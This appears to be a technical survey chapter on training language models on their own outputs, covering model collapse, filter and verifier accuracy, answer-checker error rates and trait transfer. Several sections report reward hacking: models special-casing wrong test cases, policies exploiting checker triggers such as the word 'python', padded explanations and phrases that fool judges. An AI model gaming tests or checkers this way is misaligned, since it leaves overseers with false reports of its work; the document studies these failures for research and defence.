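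$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = \nabla \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The policy writes likely responses more often, but each of them contributes a smaller gradient. The two effects cancel exactly, so the expected gradient is zero. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) derive the same result for single tokens in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* and call the unaltered policy a fixed point. In rejection sampling, the reward multiplies each term, and the expected gradient becomes $\nabla p$.

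The result holds for a whole round as well as for the first step. If $\pi_0$ is the policy that wrote the samples, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = H(\pi_0) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta),$$

where $H$ is entropy. The loss is lowest when $\pi_\theta = \pi_0$, so training starts at the optimum. A majority-vote reward pushes the policy towards agreement and eventually into collapse, but unaltered samples don't push it in any direction.

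The policy can still change in practice. A finite set of samples never matches the policy exactly, and developers often alter the sampling through temperature or truncation. The network may also fit the samples imperfectly, for instance because training restarts from an older model and stops early. These effects can be small, as in ReST, where training on unfiltered samples hardly raised the reward.

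### How sampling noise removes rare responses

A response with a probability of 1% is missing from 100 samples with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If each new policy copied the sample frequencies exactly, a missing response would have probability zero and could never return. If the response did appear, its share would rise or fall at random, and it could still disappear in any later round. With 100 samples per round, the probability that it has disappeared is about 53% after two rounds and 73% after five.

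This is consistent with the zero gradient. Averaged over many runs, the response keeps its 1% share because it becomes much more common in a few of them. But each run loses variety. The probability that two random samples differ is multiplied by $1 - 1/M$ per round on average, where $M$ is the number of samples. With 100 samples, it halves in 69 rounds.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove that if each generation learns only from a fixed number of samples from the previous one, and matches their frequencies exactly, the distribution eventually puts all its probability on a single outcome. The chance that a given outcome is the one that remains equals its original probability. They prove a similar result for a normal distribution whose mean and variance are re-estimated from samples each generation. The variance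 tends to zero, even though the estimator is unbiased and the average variance over many runs stays the same. With 100 samples per generation, the variance in a typical run shrinks by about 1% each generation.

A language model is less fragile than these examples. It never assigns a token a probability of exactly zero, and its weights are shared between prompts, so it can relearn a lost method from another problem. But a response whose probability has dropped to one in a million is effectively lost, since a round with 30 samples per prompt will almost never produce it.

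### Replacing the data and accumulating it

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, with a dataset of Wikipedia text. They split the text into blocks of 64 tokens and fine-tuned the model on them. For each block, the model then generated the next 64 tokens. These outputs formed a dataset of the same size for training the next generation. They repeated this for nine generations and ran the experiment five times.

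Shumailov and colleagues measured perplexity on real text, which is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations were trained without real text, they report that perplexity worsened by 20 to 28 points. The ninth generation continued a passage on church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in every generation, performance declined only slightly. Those models also trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the retained data may not explain the whole difference.

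Sampling noise is only one cause of the damage. The models generated text by beam search, which follows the five most probable partial continuations and returns the best one. This removes unlikely text by design, much as a very low temperature would. As expected, later generations produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability. They also produced some text that the original model would almost never have generated, which suggests that errors in the fit accumulated. A penalty on repeated phrases, meant to rule out repetition as the cause, made the results worse and doubled the perplexity.

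Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that earlier studies had mostly discarded the old data in each generation. They pre-trained sequences of language models and confirmed that performance declines if each generation's output replaces the previous data. Performance did not decline when they added the output to the original data and all earlier output. They found the same for image models and models of molecular structure. For linear regression, they proved that the test error keeps growing if the data is replaced, but stays below a fixed limit over any number of generations if the data accumulates.

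A simple model shows why. Suppose that a response has share $f$ in an original set of $M$ examples, and that each round adds $M$ samples from a policy that copies the pool exactly. In round $t$, the new samples make up only $1/(t+1)$ of the pool, so their noise changes the share with variance at most $f(1-f)/(M(t+1)^2)$. The sum over all rounds is

$$\frac{f(1-f)}{M}\left(\frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \frac{1}{16} + \dots\right) \approx 0.64\,\frac{f(1-f)}{M}.$$

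For $f = 20\%$ and $M = 100$, the standard deviation under accumulation stays below 3.2 points no matter how many rounds are run. If each round's data replaces the previous data instead, the standard deviation is 4 points after one round and about 12 after ten. This bound on accumulation covers only noise. If each round also makes the same systematic error, for instance by sampling at a low temperature, accumulation slows the drift but doesn't remove it.

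Most fine-tuning loops resemble the replacement setting. ReST-EM and iterative reasoning preference optimisation, for example, train on fresh samples from the latest policy. Some loops keep older data, including ReST, *RLHF Workflow* and the later rounds of Llama 2. But loops that replace their data usually stop after three or four rounds, and their prompts stay fixed. Restarting from the base model also restores some of what the samples have lost, but it isn't a complete remedy. The models in the Wikipedia experiment started each generation from a pre-trained model and were prompted with real text, yet they still got worse.

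Yang and colleagues link SPIN's stall to model collapse, but a collapsing policy keeps changing from round to round, whereas a stalled one stays almost the same.

### Gains in code generation without a verifier

Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple found large improvements from a single unfiltered round, which they call simple self-distillation (SSD). They sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems, removed only empty responses and single-line stubs, and fine-tuned the model on the rest without running any of the code. The next table shows single-sample accuracy on version 6 (131 problems) and version 5 (374 problems) of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming problems.

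| Model | Sampling temperature | Version 6, before → after (%) | Version 5, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 1.6 | 42.4 → 55.3 | 45.8 → 54.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.6 | 34.0 → 41.5 | 34.3 → 45.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1.2 | 66.1 → 68.2 | 69.1 → 69.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.1 | 54.5 → 57.8 | 59.6 → 63.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.2 | 69.1 → 74.4 | 67.6 → 70.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8 | 12.7 → 16.2 | 12.7 → 13.5 |

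The two Qwen instruct models improved most. Their responses also became more varied, since the larger model's pass@5 on version 6 rose from 53.5% to 71.6%. The other gains are small enough that decoding settings matter. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, used truncation when generating its later answers but not its baseline answers.

For the four Qwen models, Zhang and colleagues checked whether better decoding settings could match SSD's gains without training. The accuracy of the untrained Qwen3-30B-Instruct stayed between 41.3% and 43.5% as they changed the temperature. SSD beat the best of these settings by 11.8 points on this model and by 5.8, 2.2 and 1.1 points on the other three.

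The training lowered some models' scores on tasks other than competitive programming. The two 30B models stayed within about two points of their earlier scores, but Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on a maths competition and from 47.5% to 31.7% on shell scripting. Llama fell from 4.7% to 0.3% on the same competition, often because it wrote a program instead of giving a number.

### What altered sampling can explain

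SSD has a nonzero gradient because its samples come from an altered version of the policy's own distribution, and training moves the policy towards that version. For the Qwen instruct models, the sampler raised the temperature to 1.6, kept the 20 most probable tokens (top-k), and then kept the smallest group of these that held at least 80% of the probability (top-p).

The effect depends on the context. Only one token makes sense at some points in a program, such as a closing bracket, while several continuations could work at others, such as the start of a function. The invented example below applies the settings for the Qwen instruct models to one context of each kind.

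| Context | Before (%) | Training target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One sensible token | 98, and ten others at 0.2 each | 100 |
| Several sensible tokens | 50, 30, 16, and ten others at 0.4 each | 45, 33, 22 |

The unlikely tokens disappear in both cases, and the sensible ones become more equal. Sampling at a higher temperature can then produce different approaches with less risk of a wrong token. Even a small risk per token matters because programs are long. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a 500-token program has only a 61% chance of containing no wrong tokens. Measurements on Qwen3-30B-Instruct agree with this account. After SSD, the top-ranked tokens held more of the total probability, and raising the temperature spread the probability over more of them.

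A stress test suggests that the model doesn't learn from correct code. Zhang and colleagues sampled at temperature 2.0 without truncation, and about 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code. Many turned into multilingual gibberish partway through. Training on the full set of outputs still raised accuracy from 42.4% to 48.1%. The 48.1% is the best result from many combinations of checkpoint and decoding temperature, but neighbouring combinations came within one or two points.

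Altered sampling explains why training has any effect, but it can't explain the full gain. Without truncation, sampling at temperature $T_1$ gives each token a probability proportional to $p^{1/T_1}$. If the new model matched this distribution exactly, decoding it at temperature $T_2$ would give probabilities proportional to $p^{1/(T_1 T_2)}$, the same as decoding the old model at temperature $T_1 T_2$. Training would then do no more than a change of temperature could. In a grid of runs without truncation, the product $T_1 T_2$ predicted accuracy fairly well ($R^2 = 0.75$). But the stress test reached 48.1%, well above the untrained model's best result.

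Truncation during sampling leaves a similar gap. If the trained model fit its samples exactly, it would be equivalent to the old model with two decoding steps applied in sequence. Zhang and colleagues object that truncating first fixes the choice of tokens according to the old model's ranking, including its mistakes, but the training target takes its tokens from the same ranking. The gain that two-step decoding can't reproduce probably comes from imperfect fitting, which may change some contexts more than others and carry over between problems. Comparing SSD with the two-step decoder would help measure this part.

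Success in one round also does not mean that the procedure can be repeated safely. If the model fit each target exactly, the target of 45, 33 and 22% in the example would become 41, 33 and 26% in the next round and then 38, 33 and 29%. The model would gradually lose its preference for the first continuation as the probabilities evened out.

### A contrary result and a puzzling one

In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own solutions to programming questions, removing only malformed ones. Accuracy fell below that of the initial model on both versions of LiveCodeBench. They used a different version of the model from the Apple team's and sampled at a temperature of 0.8 with top-p at 0.95, so this isn't a strict replication. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely, whereas the sampling settings in the Apple team's Qwen runs made them less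 likely. That may explain why the results conflict, although Llama improved slightly in the Apple experiments with samples drawn at 0.8.

The same model improved when it filtered its own solutions, with no outside judge. For each solution, it first inferred the question and compared it with the real one, then checked the facts and logic, and finally judged whether the solution was correct. Lee and Liang repeated each check five times and kept a solution only if every verdict was positive. With eight solutions per question, accuracy rose from 45.1% to 49.0% on version 5 and from 37.5% to 41.9% on version 6. On maths, the average gain was 8.4 points with this filter, compared with 4.9 when the model was prompted only to judge correctness.

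*Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on explanations of its attempts instead of the attempts themselves. A software agent based on Qwen3.5-4B tries to fix a bug, reads the record of its attempt and explains what went right or wrong. SFT then trains the model only on the tokens of the explanation. After 20 updates, the agent solved 49.2% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, up from 44.2%. GRPO reached 48.0% after 40 updates. Telling the model whether its attempt had passed made no difference to the score.

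The zero-gradient argument applies here too, because the model trains on each explanation in the context in which it wrote it. With unaltered samples, the expected update would be zero, so it is unclear what produces the gain. The explanations became less varied during training, and progress levelled off after about 20 updates. External information also entered through the choice of problems, because Light and colleagues kept the 767 on which the initial model had passed the tests in one or two of three attempts.

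They also report learning on single tasks that the initial model had failed in all 64 attempts. Solve rates reached 1.75% on one and 3.29% on another. But the initial model could already have had these solve rates, since a model that solves 3.29% of its attempts has a 12% chance of failing 64 in a row, and one that solves 1.75% has a 32% chance. A third task is better evidence, because its solve rate rose from 2 in 64 attempts to 12%.

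### How accurate a filter has to be

A filter needs to favour correct responses, but it doesn't have to be accurate in absolute terms. Let $a$ and $b$ again be the shares of correct and wrong responses that pass, as in the formula for the generation-verification gap. If the next policy matches the accepted samples exactly, the odds of a correct response change by

$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = \frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}.$$

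With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.4$, a policy that starts at 20% reaches 33%, 50%, 67% and 80% in four rounds. The calculation assumes unlimited samples and a verifier that keeps making the same errors at the same rate. The second assumption would soon fail if the policy learned to exploit the verifier.

In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied how accurate a verifier must be. Their theory covers a simple case in which the data form two normally distributed clusters, an imperfect model supplies the labels, and both the verifier and the classifier trained on the surviving data are linear. It gives conditions under which a verifier selects data good enough for the best possible performance. An imperfect verifier can be enough because a classifier with plenty of data can average out wrong labels if the right ones outnumber them. If 40% of labels are right at first, the verifier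 has to accept right labels at more than 1.5 times the rate of wrong ones. Feng and colleagues also trained models to compute matrix eigenvalues and to summarise news. Unfiltered synthetic data lowered performance on both tasks, and imperfect verifiers could prevent the decline.

Wrong examples do more harm in text generation than in classification, because a model that imitates a mixture of right and wrong solutions keeps producing both. Precision, the share of accepted samples that are correct, therefore matters at every level. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026) found that when models learned from their own code, their improvement on held-out tasks grew roughly linearly as precision rose from 25% to 100%. With a strict check that ran each program, the models also kept improving from round to round. As a control, training on exact duplicates of the reference solutions made the model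 worse, so the benefit didn't come from having more training examples.

Ferbach and colleagues (2024) analysed selection by preference instead of correctness, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In each round, users see several samples and choose one, with a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, where $r$ is their reward for a response. The next model trains on the chosen samples. If the number of candidates is large and the fit is exact, the new distribution is

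$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\,e^{r(y)}.$$

This is the same update as iterative DPO with a reset reference and $\beta = 1$. If one of two equally likely responses has a reward one point higher, its share rises to 73%, 88% and 95% over three rounds. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the expected reward approaches the highest level available under the initial model. The theorem requires bounded rewards, the same preferences in every round and a model that fits the chosen samples perfectly. As the expected reward approaches this level, variation in the reward disappears. Adding a fixed share of real data in each round keeps the loop stable but lowers the reward. The theorem does not require the users' preferences to be sound, and in experiments with small images the loop amplified the biases of the reward used to select the images.

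## What a correct-answer filter does not check

Even with a perfect answer key, a correct-answer filter checks only the final answer in each response. The policy then learns to imitate the entire text of the responses that pass, including their reasoning, style and any other habits.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

Suppose that a model can solve 40% of a set of five-way multiple-choice questions and guesses on the rest. One guess in five is right, so 52% of its responses pass the filter (40% plus a fifth of 60%). Guesses make up 12/52, or 23%, of the solutions that the developers keep. If the model solves a share $s$ of the questions and a guess is right with probability $g$, the share of guesses among the kept solutions is

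$$\frac{(1-s)\,g}{s + (1-s)\,g}.$$

| Chance that a guess is right | Guesses among kept solutions, model solves 40% | Guesses among kept solutions, model solves 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (yes/no) | 43% | 82% |
| 20% (five options) | 23% | 64% |
| 1% (a number) | 1.5% | 8.3% |

STaR's CommonsenseQA experiment was among the difficult cases in this table. GPT-J started at 36.6% accuracy on the five-way questions. If it either solved a question or guessed at random, 43% of the rationales kept in the first round came from guesses. Zelikman and colleagues note that simple heuristics, such as comparing the meanings of the question and the options, reach about 30% accuracy without any reasoning. If guesses were right that often ($g$ = 30%), the share would be 74%.

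Zelikman and colleagues also describe bad rationales that passed the filter. Some were on topic but gave no reason for the answer. Others contained an unexplained claim that the question implied the answer, or were about one particular king who feels safe in his castle instead of kings in general. Readers can't easily sort good rationales from bad ones either. Crowdworkers were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's rationales to human-written ones, and Zelikman and colleagues took this as a sign that good rationales are hard to get from people.

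The filter reduces guessing on questions that the model sometimes reasons through soundly. A round of fine-tuning that fits the kept samples exactly multiplies the odds of sound reasoning over guessing by $1/g$, where $g$ is the probability that a guess is correct. On a question with five answer options, sound reasoning rises from 40% of samples to 77% after one round and 94% after two. If the model can only guess at a question, every solution that passes is a guess.

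Drawing more samples brings more of these questions into the training set, from a fifth of them with one response each to 89% with ten. This probably contributed to STaR's trouble with sampling at higher temperatures. The formula also explains why rationalisation produced so much wrong reasoning in the ReST-EM experiments. A model that has already seen the answer can always finish with it, so $g$ is close to 1 and the filter rejects almost nothing.

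A more recent measurement suggests that the problem differs greatly between models. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge whether the reasoning in a response was sufficient to justify the answer and consistent with it. On maths, a much smaller share of correct responses passed for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct than for the Qwen models. When they trained the models with GRPO on only eight problems, Llama reached its maximum training reward after 55 steps, by which point it had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama mostly memorised the answers.

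To test whether the reasoning was the cause, they fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 maths prompts before RL. One version learned from full reasoning traces and another only from the final solutions. Training on the traces made the model's reasoning support its answers more often and allowed RL on eight problems to improve the model. Training on the solutions alone did neither. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because long worked traces also teach a model mathematics and give it more room to work before answering.

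### Scoring the steps

One remedy is to check the reasoning too. In the example with 23% guesses, a step checker that rejects 80% of the guesses and 10% of the sound solutions would cut the share of guesses to 6%. But if training taught the policy to write guesses that look like sound reasoning, and the checker caught only 20% of them, the share would fall only to 21%.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes a task on which a program can score the reasoning process exactly. Training on this score with 150 steps of policy gradient raised the true score on unseen cases from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 over two runs. Rewarding only the outcome gave no learning signal in 137 of 150 steps. With a weaker checker, which tested only whether the features cited in an explanation were sufficient for the decision, the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features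 where three mattered.

Most reasoning has no exact step checker, so developers use a learned one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers. In one, 43% of the reward gained by training against a learned step checker disappeared when the researchers rephrased the responses, which means much of the gain depended on wording. Another study avoided this kind of reward hacking by using the step checker only on problems where every sampled answer was wrong. The policy then has little to gain from exploiting the step checker on problems it can already solve.

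### How often answer checkers err

The arithmetic so far assumes that the checker judges the final answer correctly, but a rule-based checker can reject "1/2" because the key contains "0.5". In one audit, four configurations of widely used maths checkers accepted 53.8% to 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. Language-model checkers are better at recognising equivalent answers in unusual formats, but often accept wrong ones. The table gives error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected from several studies.

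| Checker and task | Wrong responses accepted (%) | Right responses rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, MATH-500 | 0.0 | 10.4 |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 33.6 | 16.2 |
| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM), deliberately corrupted answers | 2.0 | 39.2 |
| Weak judge with a rubric, medicine | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| Weak judge with a rubric, science | 19.8 | 4.4 |

The effect on the training set depends on the policy's solve rate. With the language model's error rates from the table, 71% of the kept solutions are correct when the solve rate is 50%, but only 12% are correct when it is 5%.

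Unit tests usually err by accepting incorrect programs. The original tests of MBPP, a set of short programming problems, accepted 15.3% of samples that a larger set of tests rejected, although only about half of those programs were wrong on inspection. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. Tests written by a language model, in contrast, often rejected the correct patch.

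These rates come from fixed sets of responses, and they can change as the policy improves. One checker that worked without an answer key caught 68% of the wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. It also rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest, so filtering with such a checker would worsen the shortage of solutions to hard problems.

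### Which errors do the harm

Let $\rho_+$ be the share of wrong responses that the checker accepts and $\rho_-$ the share of right ones that it rejects. If the errors are otherwise random, the expected reward for a response with true reward $r$ is

$$\rho_+ + J\,r, \qquad J = 1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-.$$

The constant $\rho_+$ is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect the expected gradient of rejection sampling, which is $J\,\nabla p$ instead of $\nabla p$. Random errors therefore only slow the first update, as long as $J$ is positive. On MATH-500, $J$ is 0.90 for the rules in the table and 0.50 for the language model.

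Over a long round, accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting right ones. The factor $a/b$ in the odds formula from the previous section is now $(1-\rho_-)/\rho_+$. A checker that rejects 40% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones leaves only correct solutions. A checker that accepts 40% of wrong answers and rejects no right ones has the same $J$, 0.6, but multiplies the odds by only 2.5.

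Experiments on code generation also found that mistaken acceptances did slightly more harm than mistaken rejections. With $J$ at 0.3, models scored 14.6 when most of the checker's errors were acceptances and 16.0 when most were rejections, compared with 20.8 for a checker that made no errors. Mistaken rejections still lower performance, and in another study, correcting those made by a rule-based checker raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

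Some models lose little accuracy when many of the rewards in training are wrong. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with rewards inverted on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% inverted. Rahman and colleagues replaced part of the answer key with the model's own most frequent wrong answers. Most models did about as well as with the correct key when up to 30% of the answers were wrong. Qwen models still improved on maths and science at 70%, while Llama got worse from 50%.

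The Qwen results probably overstate how much noise is safe, because Qwen can improve even when the rewards are random. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama gained little or nothing from them. The same Qwen model could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that it had seen them in pre-training. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

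Most of these experiments used online RL. A corrupted answer key can do more harm in iterative DPO, as it did in the PACE paper's run with two samples per problem.

Checker errors that the policy can trigger at will are more harmful than random ones, and a rare error of this kind can do more damage than frequent random errors. In a controlled arithmetic task, researchers made the checker accept any response containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the trigger was the opening "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this kind of damage. The harm grew with the advantage a trigger gave and with how often the policy produced it before training.

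Developers have tried several repairs:

- **A second opinion on rejections.** One system asks a small language model only about answers that the rules have rejected. This improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step.
- **Training the judge on known tricks.** For one judge, this cut the average number of false positives during a GRPO run from 655 to 42. A new search still found phrases that fooled the improved judge 9% to 31% of the time.
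- **Correcting the answer key.** In one study, checking the labels again was the only remedy that worked against wrong reference answers. Adjusting the gradient for the known error rate did not help.

### Variety over rounds

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) compared three loops, checking answers against a key in every round. One used only SFT, one used DPO after an initial round of SFT, and one alternated between the two. They sampled 50 solutions per problem at a temperature of 0.75. The table shows Mistral-7B's test accuracy after the initial SFT on the dataset and in the best later round.

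| Test | Initial SFT (%) | Iterative SFT (%) | Iterative DPO (%) | Alternating (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 73.4 | 77.8 | 79.9 | 79.6 |
| GSM8K | 61.8 | 68.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| MATH | 11.6 | 15.4 | 15.3 | 17.6 |
| MBPP (code) | 35.2 | 35.8 | 37.0 | 36.4 |

Picking the best round by test score flatters all three loops. Even so, accuracy levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds.

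Across three models, DPO or the alternating loop did best on datasets where the initial model got more than half of its samples right, and SFT alone usually did best on the rest. This pattern holds in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. It fits the gradients derived earlier, in which wrong solutions add most to the training signal when mistakes are rare.

The solutions became more alike while accuracy rose. Wu and colleagues counted distinct word sequences and distinct equations, and used embeddings to measure differences in meaning. All three measures fell in every loop, for both right and wrong answers. Iterative DPO preserved slightly more variety in meaning than iterative SFT.

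In theory, a right/wrong filter keeps the proportions among correct solutions unchanged, so the loss of variety has to come from another part of the loop. The sampling temperature is a likely source. Suppose a single token decides between two valid methods and the policy chooses the first 75% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of 0.75 raises that to 81%. If each new policy copies its training samples exactly and is sampled at the same temperature, the share rises to 88% and then 93% over the next two rounds. The second method's share has then fallen from 25% to 7%, although both methods pass the filter. A temperature slightly above 1, like the 1.1 that *B-STaR* settled on, would make the shares more even. Overfitting to a few solutions per problem also reduces variety, and changing the temperature wouldn't prevent it.

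### Whether the loop teaches anything new

Wu and colleagues also tested whether models from later rounds could solve problems that the initial model could not. They collected the test problems that a later model got right and the initial model got wrong, then gave the initial model up to 64 attempts at each. It solved nearly all of them at least once. They conclude that the loop mainly taught the model to select answers it could already produce.

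This evidence is weaker than it looks for CommonsenseQA, because 64 random guesses at a five-choice question would almost certainly include the right answer. It is more convincing for MATH and code, where guessing rarely succeeds.

The debate over pass@k concerns the same question. If training raised the solve rate from 10% to 60% on half the problems and lowered it from 10% to 0.1% on the rest, pass@1, the usual accuracy score, would triple from 10% to 30%, but pass@64 would fall from nearly 100% to 53%.

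Results from 2026 on pass@k differ, partly because the studies used different kinds of labels. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which training on the model's own wrong answers as labels pushed pass@k below the base model's for all $k$ above 1. In another study, which used majority voting, three models became unable to solve 21.6% of the problems and newly able to solve only 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed level or rose. With correct labels, Rahman and colleagues found that pass@4, pass@8 and pass@16 all rose in every combination of model and subject they tested with eight training problems. ReST-EM, which used an answer key, had also improved pass@k.

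A rise in pass@16 doesn't show whether a model has learned to solve new problems. If its solve rate on a problem rises from 5% to 20%, pass@16 rises from 56% to 97%, even though the model could already solve the problem. Distinguishing new ability from better selection requires much larger values of $k$ and problems whose answers are hard to guess.

Variety can also be a misleading measure. In Rahman's experiments, Llama's responses were more varied than Qwen's, but Llama generalised worse. Counting only responses whose reasoning supported the answer removed Llama's advantage in variety on maths. Wu's measures also include responses whose reasoning doesn't support the answer, so some of the lost variety may have been in bad reasoning. The drop in distinct equations among correct answers is harder to explain this way.

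After training on GSM8K, Wu and colleagues tested their models on algebra problems at five levels of difficulty. Iterative SFT and the alternating loop lowered overall accuracy, while iterative DPO raised it but widened the relative gap between the easiest and hardest levels. They infer that the model improved on easy problems at the expense of hard ones, but the gap can widen without any loss on hard problems. If accuracy rises from 40% to 50% on the easiest level and stays at 5% on the hardest, their measure of the gap rises from 0.875 to 0.90.

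Rahman and colleagues drew their training problems equally from different difficulty levels. They sampled 16 responses to each problem and excluded problems that the model always or never solved. This prevents easy problems from dominating the data, but it doesn't remove lucky guesses. If the model guesses at random on a question with five options, at least one of its 16 responses will be correct 97% of the time. Requiring at least eight correct responses would exclude over 99% of such questions, but also many hard ones that the model can sometimes solve. Balancing by difficulty therefore works best where lucky answers are rare or where developers also check the reasoning.

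### Traits that pass a perfect filter

Training on the kept responses can also change the model's behaviour even when the filter makes no errors. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of several test cases was wrong. The model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one, which they counted as a hack. When a system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if that required special cases, it wrote one 28% of the time.

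In one experiment, researchers chose honest solutions from ten samples per problem and removed any remaining hacks, which left 146 examples. They then trained the model on these examples without the system prompt that had encouraged hacking. The trained model hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. When the researchers kept the system prompt in the training examples, the hack rate fell, as one would expect from training on honest solutions.

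The reasoning before the code may explain this result. Half of the kept responses mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. Training on these responses without the system prompt taught the model to think about passing tests without being asked to. STaR's rationalisation similarly generates reasoning with a hint and removes the hint before training.

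The same 146 examples raised the hack rate of GPT-4o but lowered the rates of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often before training. When a model already hacks a lot, the honest examples presumably outweigh the suspicious reasoning. In every model, leaving out the system prompt still produced more hacking than keeping it. Azarbal and colleagues tested only this task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they doubt that the effect explains hacking in today's leading models. Training on the code without the reasoning would test more directly whether the reasoning is responsible.

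**Subliminal learning.** A trait can also pass through data that has no visible connection to it, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. They prompted a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as the cat, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. A student trained only on the numbers then named that animal as its favourite more often.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 number sequences per dataset, after removing responses that contained anything else. They used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small added matrices. A setting called the rank determines the size of these matrices. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in its answers after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher model. Before this training, the rate was 8.9%.

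| System prompt in training | System prompt in the test | Rank 8 (%) | Rank 32 (%) | Rank 256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | Qwen's default | 20.8 | 50.4 | 22.0 |
| Qwen's default | Empty | 12.9 | 12.9 | 10.7 |
| ChatGPT's | ChatGPT's | 97.9 | 95.7 | 17.9 |
| ChatGPT's | Qwen's default | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The effect can be very large, but it depends on the test prompt matching the training prompt. Nief and colleagues found that it was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They found it in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. When they switched on the added matrices only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, most of the effect remained, so the model had tied the preference to that word.

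They conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way for traits to spread. That seems fair for the models they tested, although Cloud and colleagues also found subliminal learning in models trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method is not public. In a self-training loop, the teacher and student are versions of the same model, which should make traits easier to transfer. But developers who train all the weights may avoid this, and an ordinary loop doesn't give the teacher an unusual preference to pass on.

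Azarbal's effect was probably not mainly of this kind, because it carried over to different base models and the data contained explicit reasoning about the tests.

**Changing the training prompts.** The simplest remedy for traits that come from a prompt is to train with the prompt that produced the responses. Azarbal also describes recontextualisation, the reverse of the hacking experiment. The model generates responses under a prompt that discourages bad behaviour, then trains on them under a more permissive one. The aim is to teach the model to behave well even when the prompt permits bad behaviour. Varying the system prompt within one training set might also weaken a trait tied to particular words, but this is a guess, because each run that Nief and colleagues report used only one training prompt.

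### Auditing the kept data

Developers can't rely on the training record to detect errors in the filter. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves this for records that contain every prompt, response, reward and gradient, but no information about correctness beyond the checker's verdicts. Training uses only the verdict, so when a response passes, the record is the same whether the response is right or the checker is wrong. To find the checker's errors, someone has to judge a sample of the responses by other means.

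Even a small audit can find problems that automated checks miss. Azarbal and colleagues read many of their examples and searched the reasoning for words such as "incorrect" and "test". They found two or three hacks that the language-model judge had missed. In a study of code training, 16 samples per task were enough to predict which tests would reward wrong programs. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the wrongly rewarded responses.

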